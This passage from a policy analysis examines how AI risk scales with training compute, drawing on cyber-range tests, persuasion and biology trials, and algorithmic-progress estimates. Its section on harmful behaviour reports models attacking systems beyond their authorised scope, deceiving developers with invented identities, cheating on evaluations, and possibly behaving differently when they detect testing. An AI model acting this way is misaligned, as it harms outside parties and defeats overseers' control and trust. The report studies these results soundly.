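How steeply risk rises with ability depends partly on what stronger models can do for an attacker and partly on what harm they do unprompted. Researchers test these separately. Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone directs it to try, often without the safeguards that ordinary users face, while behavioural tests measure how often it does something harmful that nobody requested. Misuse requires only the ability, because a person supplies the intent, but loss of control also requires a tendency to do harm unprompted.

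Few of these tests isolate the effect of training compute, because most compare successive commercial models, which also differ in their data and training methods. The results therefore show how fast measured danger grows over time more clearly than they show how much a compute cut would reduce it.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier, but no public model completed all 32.

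In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their nine successes would still split at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time.

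The average number of steps completed rose by less than 40 percent between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview, while the rate of full success rose from zero to 30 percent. Long chains of steps can produce this pattern. If an attack needs 32 independent steps and each works 90 percent of the time, the whole attack works about 3 percent of the time (0.9^32). If each step works 98 percent of the time, the whole attack works 52 percent of the time.

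| Failure rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Chance if the failure rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 52% |
| 2% | 52% | 27% |
| 5% | 19% | 3% |

A compute cut that doubled the failure rate would therefore prevent about a quarter of successful attacks by the most reliable model in the table and more than four fifths of those by the least reliable. But halving compute may raise the failure rate by much less. Halving compute increases reducible loss by 13 percent, and if the failure rate rose by the same percentage, a 30 percent success rate would fall only to about 26 percent. The failure rate would have to rise by more than half to bring the success rate down to 15 percent, the level proportionality requires. Nobody has measured how the failure rate changes with compute on these tests.

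Real attacks are also less regular than this calculation assumes. If all the steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at its first failure, an average of 16 completed steps would imply a 22 percent chance of finishing, or about two full successes in ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had none, perhaps because a few steps were much harder than the rest.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that leading models' time horizon on its narrower cyber tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Training compute doubles every 5.2 months on Epoch AI's trend, so by this rough comparison, ability on these tasks grew slightly faster than compute.

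Better methods produced some of that growth. If methods improve threefold a year, as in the estimate MIRI cites, and compute grows fivefold, the combined effect is like a 15-fold increase in compute each year, or a doubling about every three months. The elasticity of the cyber time horizon to compute, with methods held fixed, would then be about 0.65. AISI's earlier estimate that the time horizon doubles every eight months gives an elasticity of about 0.4. Whitfill and colleagues measured a slope of 0.45 for time horizons in general.

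Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded AISI's trend, which could mean the elasticity is higher. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models marked a new trend, because both solved nearly all of its longest tasks. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so its results understate what the models can do. In the network simulations it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. A cap on training compute would not stop an attacker from buying more tokens.

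Later models made the comparison with compute harder. AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These results show that some threshold lies between the older model and the newer ones, but without training compute figures they can't show how much the models differ in compute. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended.

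The security-testing company Irregular found a more gradual improvement on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the easiest group of challenges rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra, a 4.5-fold increase. Success rose faster than compute only if Astra used less than 4.5 times Sol's compute, and even then better methods could account for some of the gain.

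### Political persuasion

The best evidence on how a potentially dangerous ability changes with training compute comes from research on persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. In each persuasive conversation, a model tried to change a participant's view on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The 19 models' training compute ranged from about 7 × 10^21 to an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

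Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13). Some of that gain could have come from how each developer fine-tuned its models, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave a group of open models identical chat training. Among those models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points.

GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by about 10.5 points. On the overall trend, training a similar model with a tenth of the compute would reduce that shift by about 15 percent, and halving the compute would reduce it by less than 5 percent. If harm follows the average shift in opinion, its elasticity with respect to compute is about 0.07, far below the 1 that proportionality requires. Harm might rise more steeply with compute if it depends on persuading a few people to do something extreme, which these experiments didn't test.

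Changes made after pre-training mattered more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues treated as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. On the fitted trend, producing that difference would take about 160 times as much compute. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, Llama 3.1 8B improved from about 6 to 9 points and became at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, which, by the estimate they used, took about 50 times as much compute to train.

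Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than a tenfold cut in training compute would remove. A developer subject to a compute cap could therefore recover much of the lost persuasiveness with little effort, although the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

### Help with laboratory biology

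A model that answers questions about viruses well may still be of little help in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models alongside the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

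The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), and the trial found no significant benefit from AI. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had limited ability to detect a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

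If AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at an entire attack, removing the models altogether would prevent only about 30 percent of their successful attempts, or about 60 percent at the top of the interval. A compute cap could remove most of the danger that AI adds and still leave much of the total danger, because some of that danger comes from information already on the internet.

Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues monitored. The exception was the final stage of molecular cloning, where people must choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. Such a bottleneck could make danger rise abruptly, because improvements elsewhere achieve little until models can handle the hardest step. The trial can't show whether that happens, or at what amount of compute, because it tested only models from mid-2025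 and let participants switch freely between them.

Some biological risks may come from models trained with far less compute than a leading chatbot. Developers train specialised models on DNA or protein sequences, for example to predict how proteins fold or to design new ones. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. MIRI's draft treaty would let developers train a model with that much compute, subject to approval and monitoring. Any risk from specialised models below a compute cap would remain, however much the cap reduced the training compute of larger models.

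Nobody knows how large the catastrophic risk from AI is. Restricting AI models' training data is one alternative to limiting compute. AISI assessed this approach for protein models that anyone can download and found it effective and selective, though later fine-tuning might undo it.

### Harmful behaviour and model scale

Tests of ability assume that a person wants the harm. Whether larger models are more likely to cause it unprompted is a different question, and controlled evidence is scarce. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined how models fail as they grow. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the part that comes from repeating the same mistake, and variance, the part that comes from giving inconsistent answers. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is

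error-incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance)

A model scores 0 if it always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues compare the first case to a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and the second to one that causes something like an industrial accident.

Among models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on the easy questions in a test of general knowledge. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or increased with size, though the trend was noisy. Model size is only a stand-in for training compute.

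Incoherence is the share of error that comes from inconsistent mistakes, so it can rise while a model becomes safer in every respect. Suppose a larger model's total error falls from 40 to 20 and incoherence rises from 50 to 70 percent. Error from consistent mistakes then falls from 20 to 6, and error from inconsistent ones falls from 20 to 14. The study is therefore better evidence of the kind of failure to expect than of how often failures will happen.

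Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable models attempting hard tasks are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If that is right, the risk of a deliberate AI takeover may rise less steeply than ability does, because a model that behaves erratically would struggle to complete a long plan. But tasks that are hard for current models may be easy for larger ones, and on easy tasks larger models became more consistent. Repeatedly giving the same wrong answer on a knowledge test is also very different from having a hidden goal.

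Other tests count harmful actions directly. In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models in a simulated security test with limits on what they could attack (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state clearly that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still sometimes attacked other systems.

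The rate rose 4.6-fold from Sol to Astra, but no public figures show how much more compute Astra used, so we can't tell how the behaviour scales with compute. The rate rose much faster than compute if Astra used twice as much, but more slowly if it used ten times as much. The rate also depends on how often a model attempts such attacks and how often it succeeds. If Astra attempted them twice as often as Sol and succeeded 2.3 times as often when it tried, the increase would be the same.

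OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In its safety documentation, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks produced 34 serious warnings for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both results could be correct, because a model might behave better in everyday work and worse in a security test, where attacking is part of the job. If so, whether harmful behaviour appears to rise or fall with scale depends heavily on the situations tested. AISI adds that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and acted differently as a result.

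AISI's other results don't show a clear relationship with scale either. Axios reported in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. In a separate exercise in July 2026, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took two, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

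### From test results to harm

AISI ran its Zero Energy and supply-chain tests with safeguards disabled, but most users of commercial models face filters and monitoring. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but later needed several hours. Misuse through commercial services could therefore become harder even as the models themselves become more dangerous.

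Protections of this kind don't last once a developer lets anyone download a model, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best downloadable models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The number of copies matters as much as the quality of each one. A model that succeeds 52 percent of the time has about a 97 percent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, while one that succeeds 3 percent of the time needs about a hundred attempts to reach the same chance. AISI put the cost of a long run on its network simulations at about $85 for two of Anthropic's models and as little as $1.19 for a downloadable one. At $85 each, a hundred runs would cost $8,500, which many criminal groups could afford. A cap on training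 compute doesn't limit repeated attempts, though a cap on hardware might.

This calculation changes if failed attempts can expose an attacker to defenders. Suppose defenders catch one failed attempt in ten and can then stop the campaign. An attacker who keeps trying until he succeeds or is caught would succeed about 92 percent of the time with the stronger model but only 26 percent of the time with the weaker one. A compute cut that makes models less reliable therefore reduces risk more when defenders are alert.

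Current tests include few of these defences. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection but no security team, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which used a different set of simulated networks, found that models left warning signs when they faced defences and were far from reliable at completing whole attacks.

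Severity is even harder to infer from a test score. In Zero Energy, a model wins by recovering the scrambled password of one administrator at a small fictional company. Taking over that account might cost a real company millions, while the same skill used against a hospital network or a power grid could kill people. The harm depends on the target, how many organizations share the same weakness and how quickly they recover, none of which the test measures.

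## How quickly better methods undo a compute cut

A fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive because training methods keep improving. How quickly this happens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Better methods make up for a tenfold cut in compute in about two years at the lowest rate and about seven months at the highest.

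### How researchers estimate the rate

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured improvement depends on the target accuracy. New methods seem to add little when the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute. They seem to explain nearly all the progress when the target is hard, because old methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

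The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fits a scaling law to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, treating better methods as if they made the model and its training data larger by a constant percentage each year. It finds that the pre-training compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later Epoch AI piece by one of the paper's authors, gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The fit assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which the same author now calls "clearly false". Correcting for this could make the estimate much lower or higher.

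*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses newer models and its own capability scale, on which GPT-5 is about 0.55 points above GPT-4.5. Its central estimates are a gain of 0.39 points from a tenfold increase in compute and about 0.3 points from each year of better methods. At these rates, better methods make up for a tenfold compute cut in about 1.3 years, and each year of them adds as much capability as a sixfold increase in compute.

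Plausible estimates of progress in methods range from none to 50-fold a year, mainly because the effect of compute is hard to measure. The estimate uses 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. Using only Llama 2 gives fourfold progress a year, and using only Llama 3.1, where extra compute helped less, gives 20-fold. If compute matters less, methods must account for more of the observed improvement. A compute cut would then remove less capability, and better methods would make up the loss sooner.

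MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gives the fastest estimates. Scher asked how quickly developers reproduce a capability with less compute after someone first achieves it. For each of a series of scores on a general capability index, he tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that score and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average using his own weights was about 60-fold.

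Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The highest figure is for a score that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, but methods had not improved that much in a week. Removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model lowers the weighted average to 44-fold and leaves the median unchanged. Scher also compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart, and the newer one was better despite using about a tenth of the compute. He expects about 20-fold progress over the next year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

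These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, while Scher's includes gains from later training and from learning from stronger models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models it identifies as having learned from stronger ones. Developers may also have trained newer models to do well on the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. After reviewing the evidence, Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

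### How long a cut lasts

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, better methods make up for a k-fold cut after

years = ln k/ln g

The last column of the table shows what a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would have to fall to after one year to stay equally strict.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time to offset a halving | Time to offset a tenfold cut | Time to offset a 500-fold cut | Equally strict cap after one year |
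|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 5.7 years | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.5 years | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months | 2.2 years | 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 1.5 years | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP |

These times show when capped developers regain the capability that the cut took away. By then, developers without a cap would also have better methods and would still be ahead. The proportionality claim compares the worlds with and without the cut at the same date, so better methods don't automatically refute it.

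Better methods can still weaken the case for the claim that risk falls in proportion to compute, because they lower the danger floor. The claim requires a hundredfold cut to remove 99 percent of the risk. In the earlier example of a floor spread evenly between 10^25 and 10^31 FLOP, a hundredfold cut from 10^27 FLOP removed all of the modelled risk. One year of threefold progress moves the whole range down by a factor of three. If uncapped developers still use 10^27 FLOP, the same cut then removes only 81 percent of the risk. After a year of 60-fold progress, it removes 53 percent.

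A government could keep lowering the cap, but enforcement would get harder. MIRI's draft treaty would not monitor training below 10^22 FLOP. If methods improved threefold a year, a run of that size could match the original capability of a 10^24 FLOP run after about four years. If they improved 16-fold a year, it could do so after about 20 months. The treaty would also let anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At full speed, those chips need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but after a tenfold improvement in methods they could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks. *The Closing Window* warns that limiting compute would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

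Secret training also gets cheaper as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this growth cuts the cost of training a given model almost fourfold a year.

Scher's faster rates are most relevant to a cap set well below the strongest existing models. Capped developers would know those models are possible, and could copy published methods and train on the models' outputs. Once they had caught up, further progress would depend on new discoveries, so the slower estimates would probably be a better guide.

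### Whether methods keep improving under a cap

All of these offset times depend on the assumption that a cap doesn't slow the search for better methods. Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett who forecast transformative AI) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) with 36 innovations that developers used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute used in the experiments that each original paper reported, and recorded the hardware's speed where he could.

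About half of the 36 innovations used no more compute than training GPT-2, a model from 2019. A limit of 8 H100 chips would also have allowed about half. Nine needed almost no training compute because most were faster ways to do the same mathematics, although testing them often took many chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His data are even less encouraging for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The published experiments for each of the 36 innovations used less than that in total, so the treaty's ceiling on training runs would not have blocked any of them. Two thirds of the innovations used less than 10^22 FLOP, too little for the treaty's monitoring to apply.

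However, the published figures leave out failed experiments and early exploration, which could have used much more compute. They also often leave out the larger tests that show whether an idea still works at scale, and the earlier research it builds on. Barnett couldn't include secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI, and he left out improvements made after pre-training. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so better methods may need less compute to develop than was used in the past.

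The compute used for innovations, excluding those that needed almost none, also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the trend continues, the median innovation will use 10^24 FLOP in 2028, when a cap at that level could slow research. Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, so losing half of them could remove much more or much less than half of the progress.

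Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that a few innovations matter far more than the rest, and that their benefits depend on scale. They trained small models with and without major improvements, and compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

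Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that improvement came from the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more as compute grows. The other changes in the estimate, which help about equally at every scale, improved efficiency only 2.6-fold over the 11 years.

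If this is right, capping compute would also hold back much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Developers could still adopt methods that work better at scale, but the benefit would stop growing when their compute did. If only the improvements that work at every scale continued, at their historical pace, better methods would take about 26 years to offset a tenfold cut. Barnett's data suggest this scenario understates how much developers could still discover, since the original Transformer experiments used just 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Such a discovery could happen under almost any proposed cap, but capped developers would benefit less from it.

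The 26-year figure also relies on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 estimates are for compute several orders of magnitude greater. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better training data or improvements after pre-training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on scale.

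*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the gains usually credited to algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a small experiment in which replacing GPT-2's kind of training data with a 2025 collection helped more than updating the model's design and training recipe. A cap on training runs would not stop developers from selecting better text, though some ways of improving data take a lot of compute. For example, generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model.

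In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, developers need compute for experiments, so a broad cap would likewise slow the improvement of methods. That would support the proportionality claim. Suppose methods improve sixfold a year without a cap and threefold a year with one. After two years, capped developers' methods would be behind by a factor of four, so a tenfold cut in compute would have the effect of a 40-fold cut. A cap on only large training runs would probably slow methods less, because it leaves most experiments alone.

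### Getting more from the same training compute

Developers can also respond to a cap by using their compute differently, for example on reasoning training, which turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind, compared OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model, with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Accuracy rose from 48 to 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses that the additional training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using that much compute for more pre-training would hardly have improved the scores.

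Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. On the tests used, this change could make up for a tenfold cut. But developers can't get the same gain again for so little compute. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the compute used in training. A cap that counts both stages of training would then limit reasoning training too. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), MIRI's draft treaty also sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on training added to an existing model.

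A second substitute is inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts a hypothesis from 2023 that halving training compute and doubling inference compute leaves performance unchanged. If so, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would need ten times as much inference compute for each task. Scher cites a study in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A tenfold increase would bring that to $240, which would deter few attackers. The increase would matter much more to someone trying to run millions of copies of a model on a limited number of chips.

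Extra inference is probably a weaker substitute for training on difficult tasks. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes, in theory, a model that produces many answers and a scoring system that picks the best. It finds that producing more answers beats more training if the task is easy enough and the scoring is good, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. Extra inference may therefore help more with writing a computer exploit, which an attacker can test immediately, than with designing a pathogen, which is slow and difficult to test. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold regime it reviewed counts training compute, and none attaches duties to inference.

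Distillation from a stronger model can save even more training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's capability with 3 percent of its training compute. Rules that count only the smaller model's training leave out the compute used to train the stronger one. But distillation mostly spreads capabilities that already exist. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation won't give developers at that limit capabilities beyond those of their best models. If a cap leaves stronger models in use, distillation makes it easier for other developers to catch up with them but does little to help anyone surpass them.

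Scher's estimates already include some of these gains, because he counted distilled models and scored reasoning models at their highest effort. Combining the tenfold gain from reasoning with his 16-fold or 60-fold rates would count some progress twice.

### Who benefits from better methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people and organizations can afford to train a model with a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget buys a more capable model, so the largest investors can exceed the capabilities of earlier models.

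Without a cap on training compute, large investors usually stay ahead and encounter dangerous capabilities first, which gives governments some time to prepare before smaller developers can reproduce them. A cap removes the advantage of using more compute than it allows. But more and more developers can still afford to train up to the cap, and better methods make the models they train there more capable.

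If the danger floor falls below the cap, the number of developers who can train a dangerous model becomes an important factor in the risk. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total annual risk is about 3 percent. If cheaper training increases their number to 30, the risk rises to 26 percent. A cap above the floor would leave the risk from smaller developers unchanged. If they account for a fifth of the total risk, the cap could cut the total by at most 80 percent, even if it removed all the risk from the largest developers.

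A smaller gap between developers could also weaken defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models exploit them. A cap would reduce that advantage. Losing it might matter less in biotechnology, where attack may be so much easier than defence that even a far better model would offer little protection.

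## Limits that bind only some developers or end

A cap that binds one company or one country changes only part of the world's compute. If a company with 60 percent of all frontier research compute halves its own, the world total falls by 30 percent. If global risk is proportional to that total, it also falls by 30 percent, rather than 50. The actual reduction may be smaller, because rivals can respond to the cap and may reach dangerous stages of development while the capped company holds back.

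### One company slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three equal labs in the same scenario as before, where full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, but a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds.

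A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the labs adopted one rule to maximize their joint payoff, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Racing labs put half their compute into capability research, but under the joint rule they would put in only 0.06 percent. This would lengthen development to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent.

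If one lab adopts the 0.06 percent share alone, it achieves 27 percent of the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that the joint rule would bring. Its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 57 percent.

When one lab cuts its research share tenfold, from 50 to 5 percent, its two rivals each reduce theirs from 50 to 44 percent. Total research compute across the three labs falls by 38 percent, but the probability of catastrophe falls by only 13 percent, from 75 to 65 percent. If all three labs made the tenfold cut, the probability would fall to 40 percent, as in the single-lab model.

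Rivals slow down in these examples because each already has a better chance of winning the prize, which makes extra speed worth relatively less. With a smaller prize, a little restraint by one lab would make the others speed up. Gan also chose the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at 50 percent, so the model isn't independent evidence of how fast real companies will go.

Safety rules that don't limit development speed don't remove the incentive to race. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, accepting voluntary safety controls and audits but no limit on development speed. If such measures led every lab in the model to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe would still fall to about 54 percent, but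 a joint rule with the same safety share would lower it to about 4 percent.

### One country slows down

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a foreign rival. Gan assumes that the rival starts six months behind the leader and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. At the start, diffusion provides 81 percent of the rival's progress.

If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. When the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the relationship is

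catch-up time/original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If diffusion provides four fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the catch-up time is about twice the lag. A follower that relies only on its own research catches up in a time equal to its lag.

The leader can therefore pause for up to a year without losing its lead, but the follower creates its own danger in the meantime. The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe when the leader restrains itself and the follower doesn't. The first three columns of figures are for the case where all danger ends when either country finishes, perhaps because the winner can use its AI to protect against the other's. The last column is for the case where the danger continues until both finish.

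| Leader's policy | Global probability | Caused by leader's AI | Caused by follower's AI | Global probability if both must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Research share cut to 2.5% | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
| Research share cut to 0.85% | 72% | 13% | 59% | 72% |
| Compute floors (5% research, 25% safety) | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
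| Research with older models only | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

If danger ends with the first arrival, a deeper cut by the leader can be worse than a moderate one. Cutting its research share 20-fold, from 50 to 2.5 percent, lowers global risk from 80 to 57 percent. Cutting it 59-fold, to 0.85 percent, removes more of the leader's own risk but gives the follower so much time in the dangerous stages that global risk falls only to 72 percent. A proportional fall would bring risk to 4 percent after the first cut and 1.4 percent after the second. Counting the follower's compute hardly changes this comparison, because the follower's research is equivalent to using only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute.

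Two of the rules reduce the risk from the leader but increase global risk when a follower is racing to catch up. If the follower is ignored, the monthly risk ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the restriction to older models lowers it to 68 percent. If the follower races, the ceiling raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the restriction raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most when its AI is already highly capable, so the leader spends longer in the most dangerous stages while the follower catches up.

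Compute floors, which set minimum shares for customers and safety research, spread the delay over the whole period and lower global risk to 41 percent. Much of their advantage comes from the larger share for safety research. When safety research stays at 5 percent, the best constant research share Gan finds is 2.5 percent, which leaves a risk of 57 percent.

The warning about unilateral rules depends heavily on when the danger ends. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes, the ceiling leaves global risk at 99 percent and the restriction to older models lowers it slightly, to 97 percent. The deeper research cut also does better than the moderate one. But no policy in the table brings global risk below 72 percent in this case.

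### Export controls as a partial test

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest real example of a partial compute limit, although they restrict the followers' hardware rather than the leader's training. If less compute substantially reduces capability, Chinese models should lag behind American ones.

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a rough guide to China's position. Epoch AI put that lag at an average of four months from January to May 2026, or 8 points on its general capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's range of four to seven months on cyber tasks comes from GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company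 Z.ai. It was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

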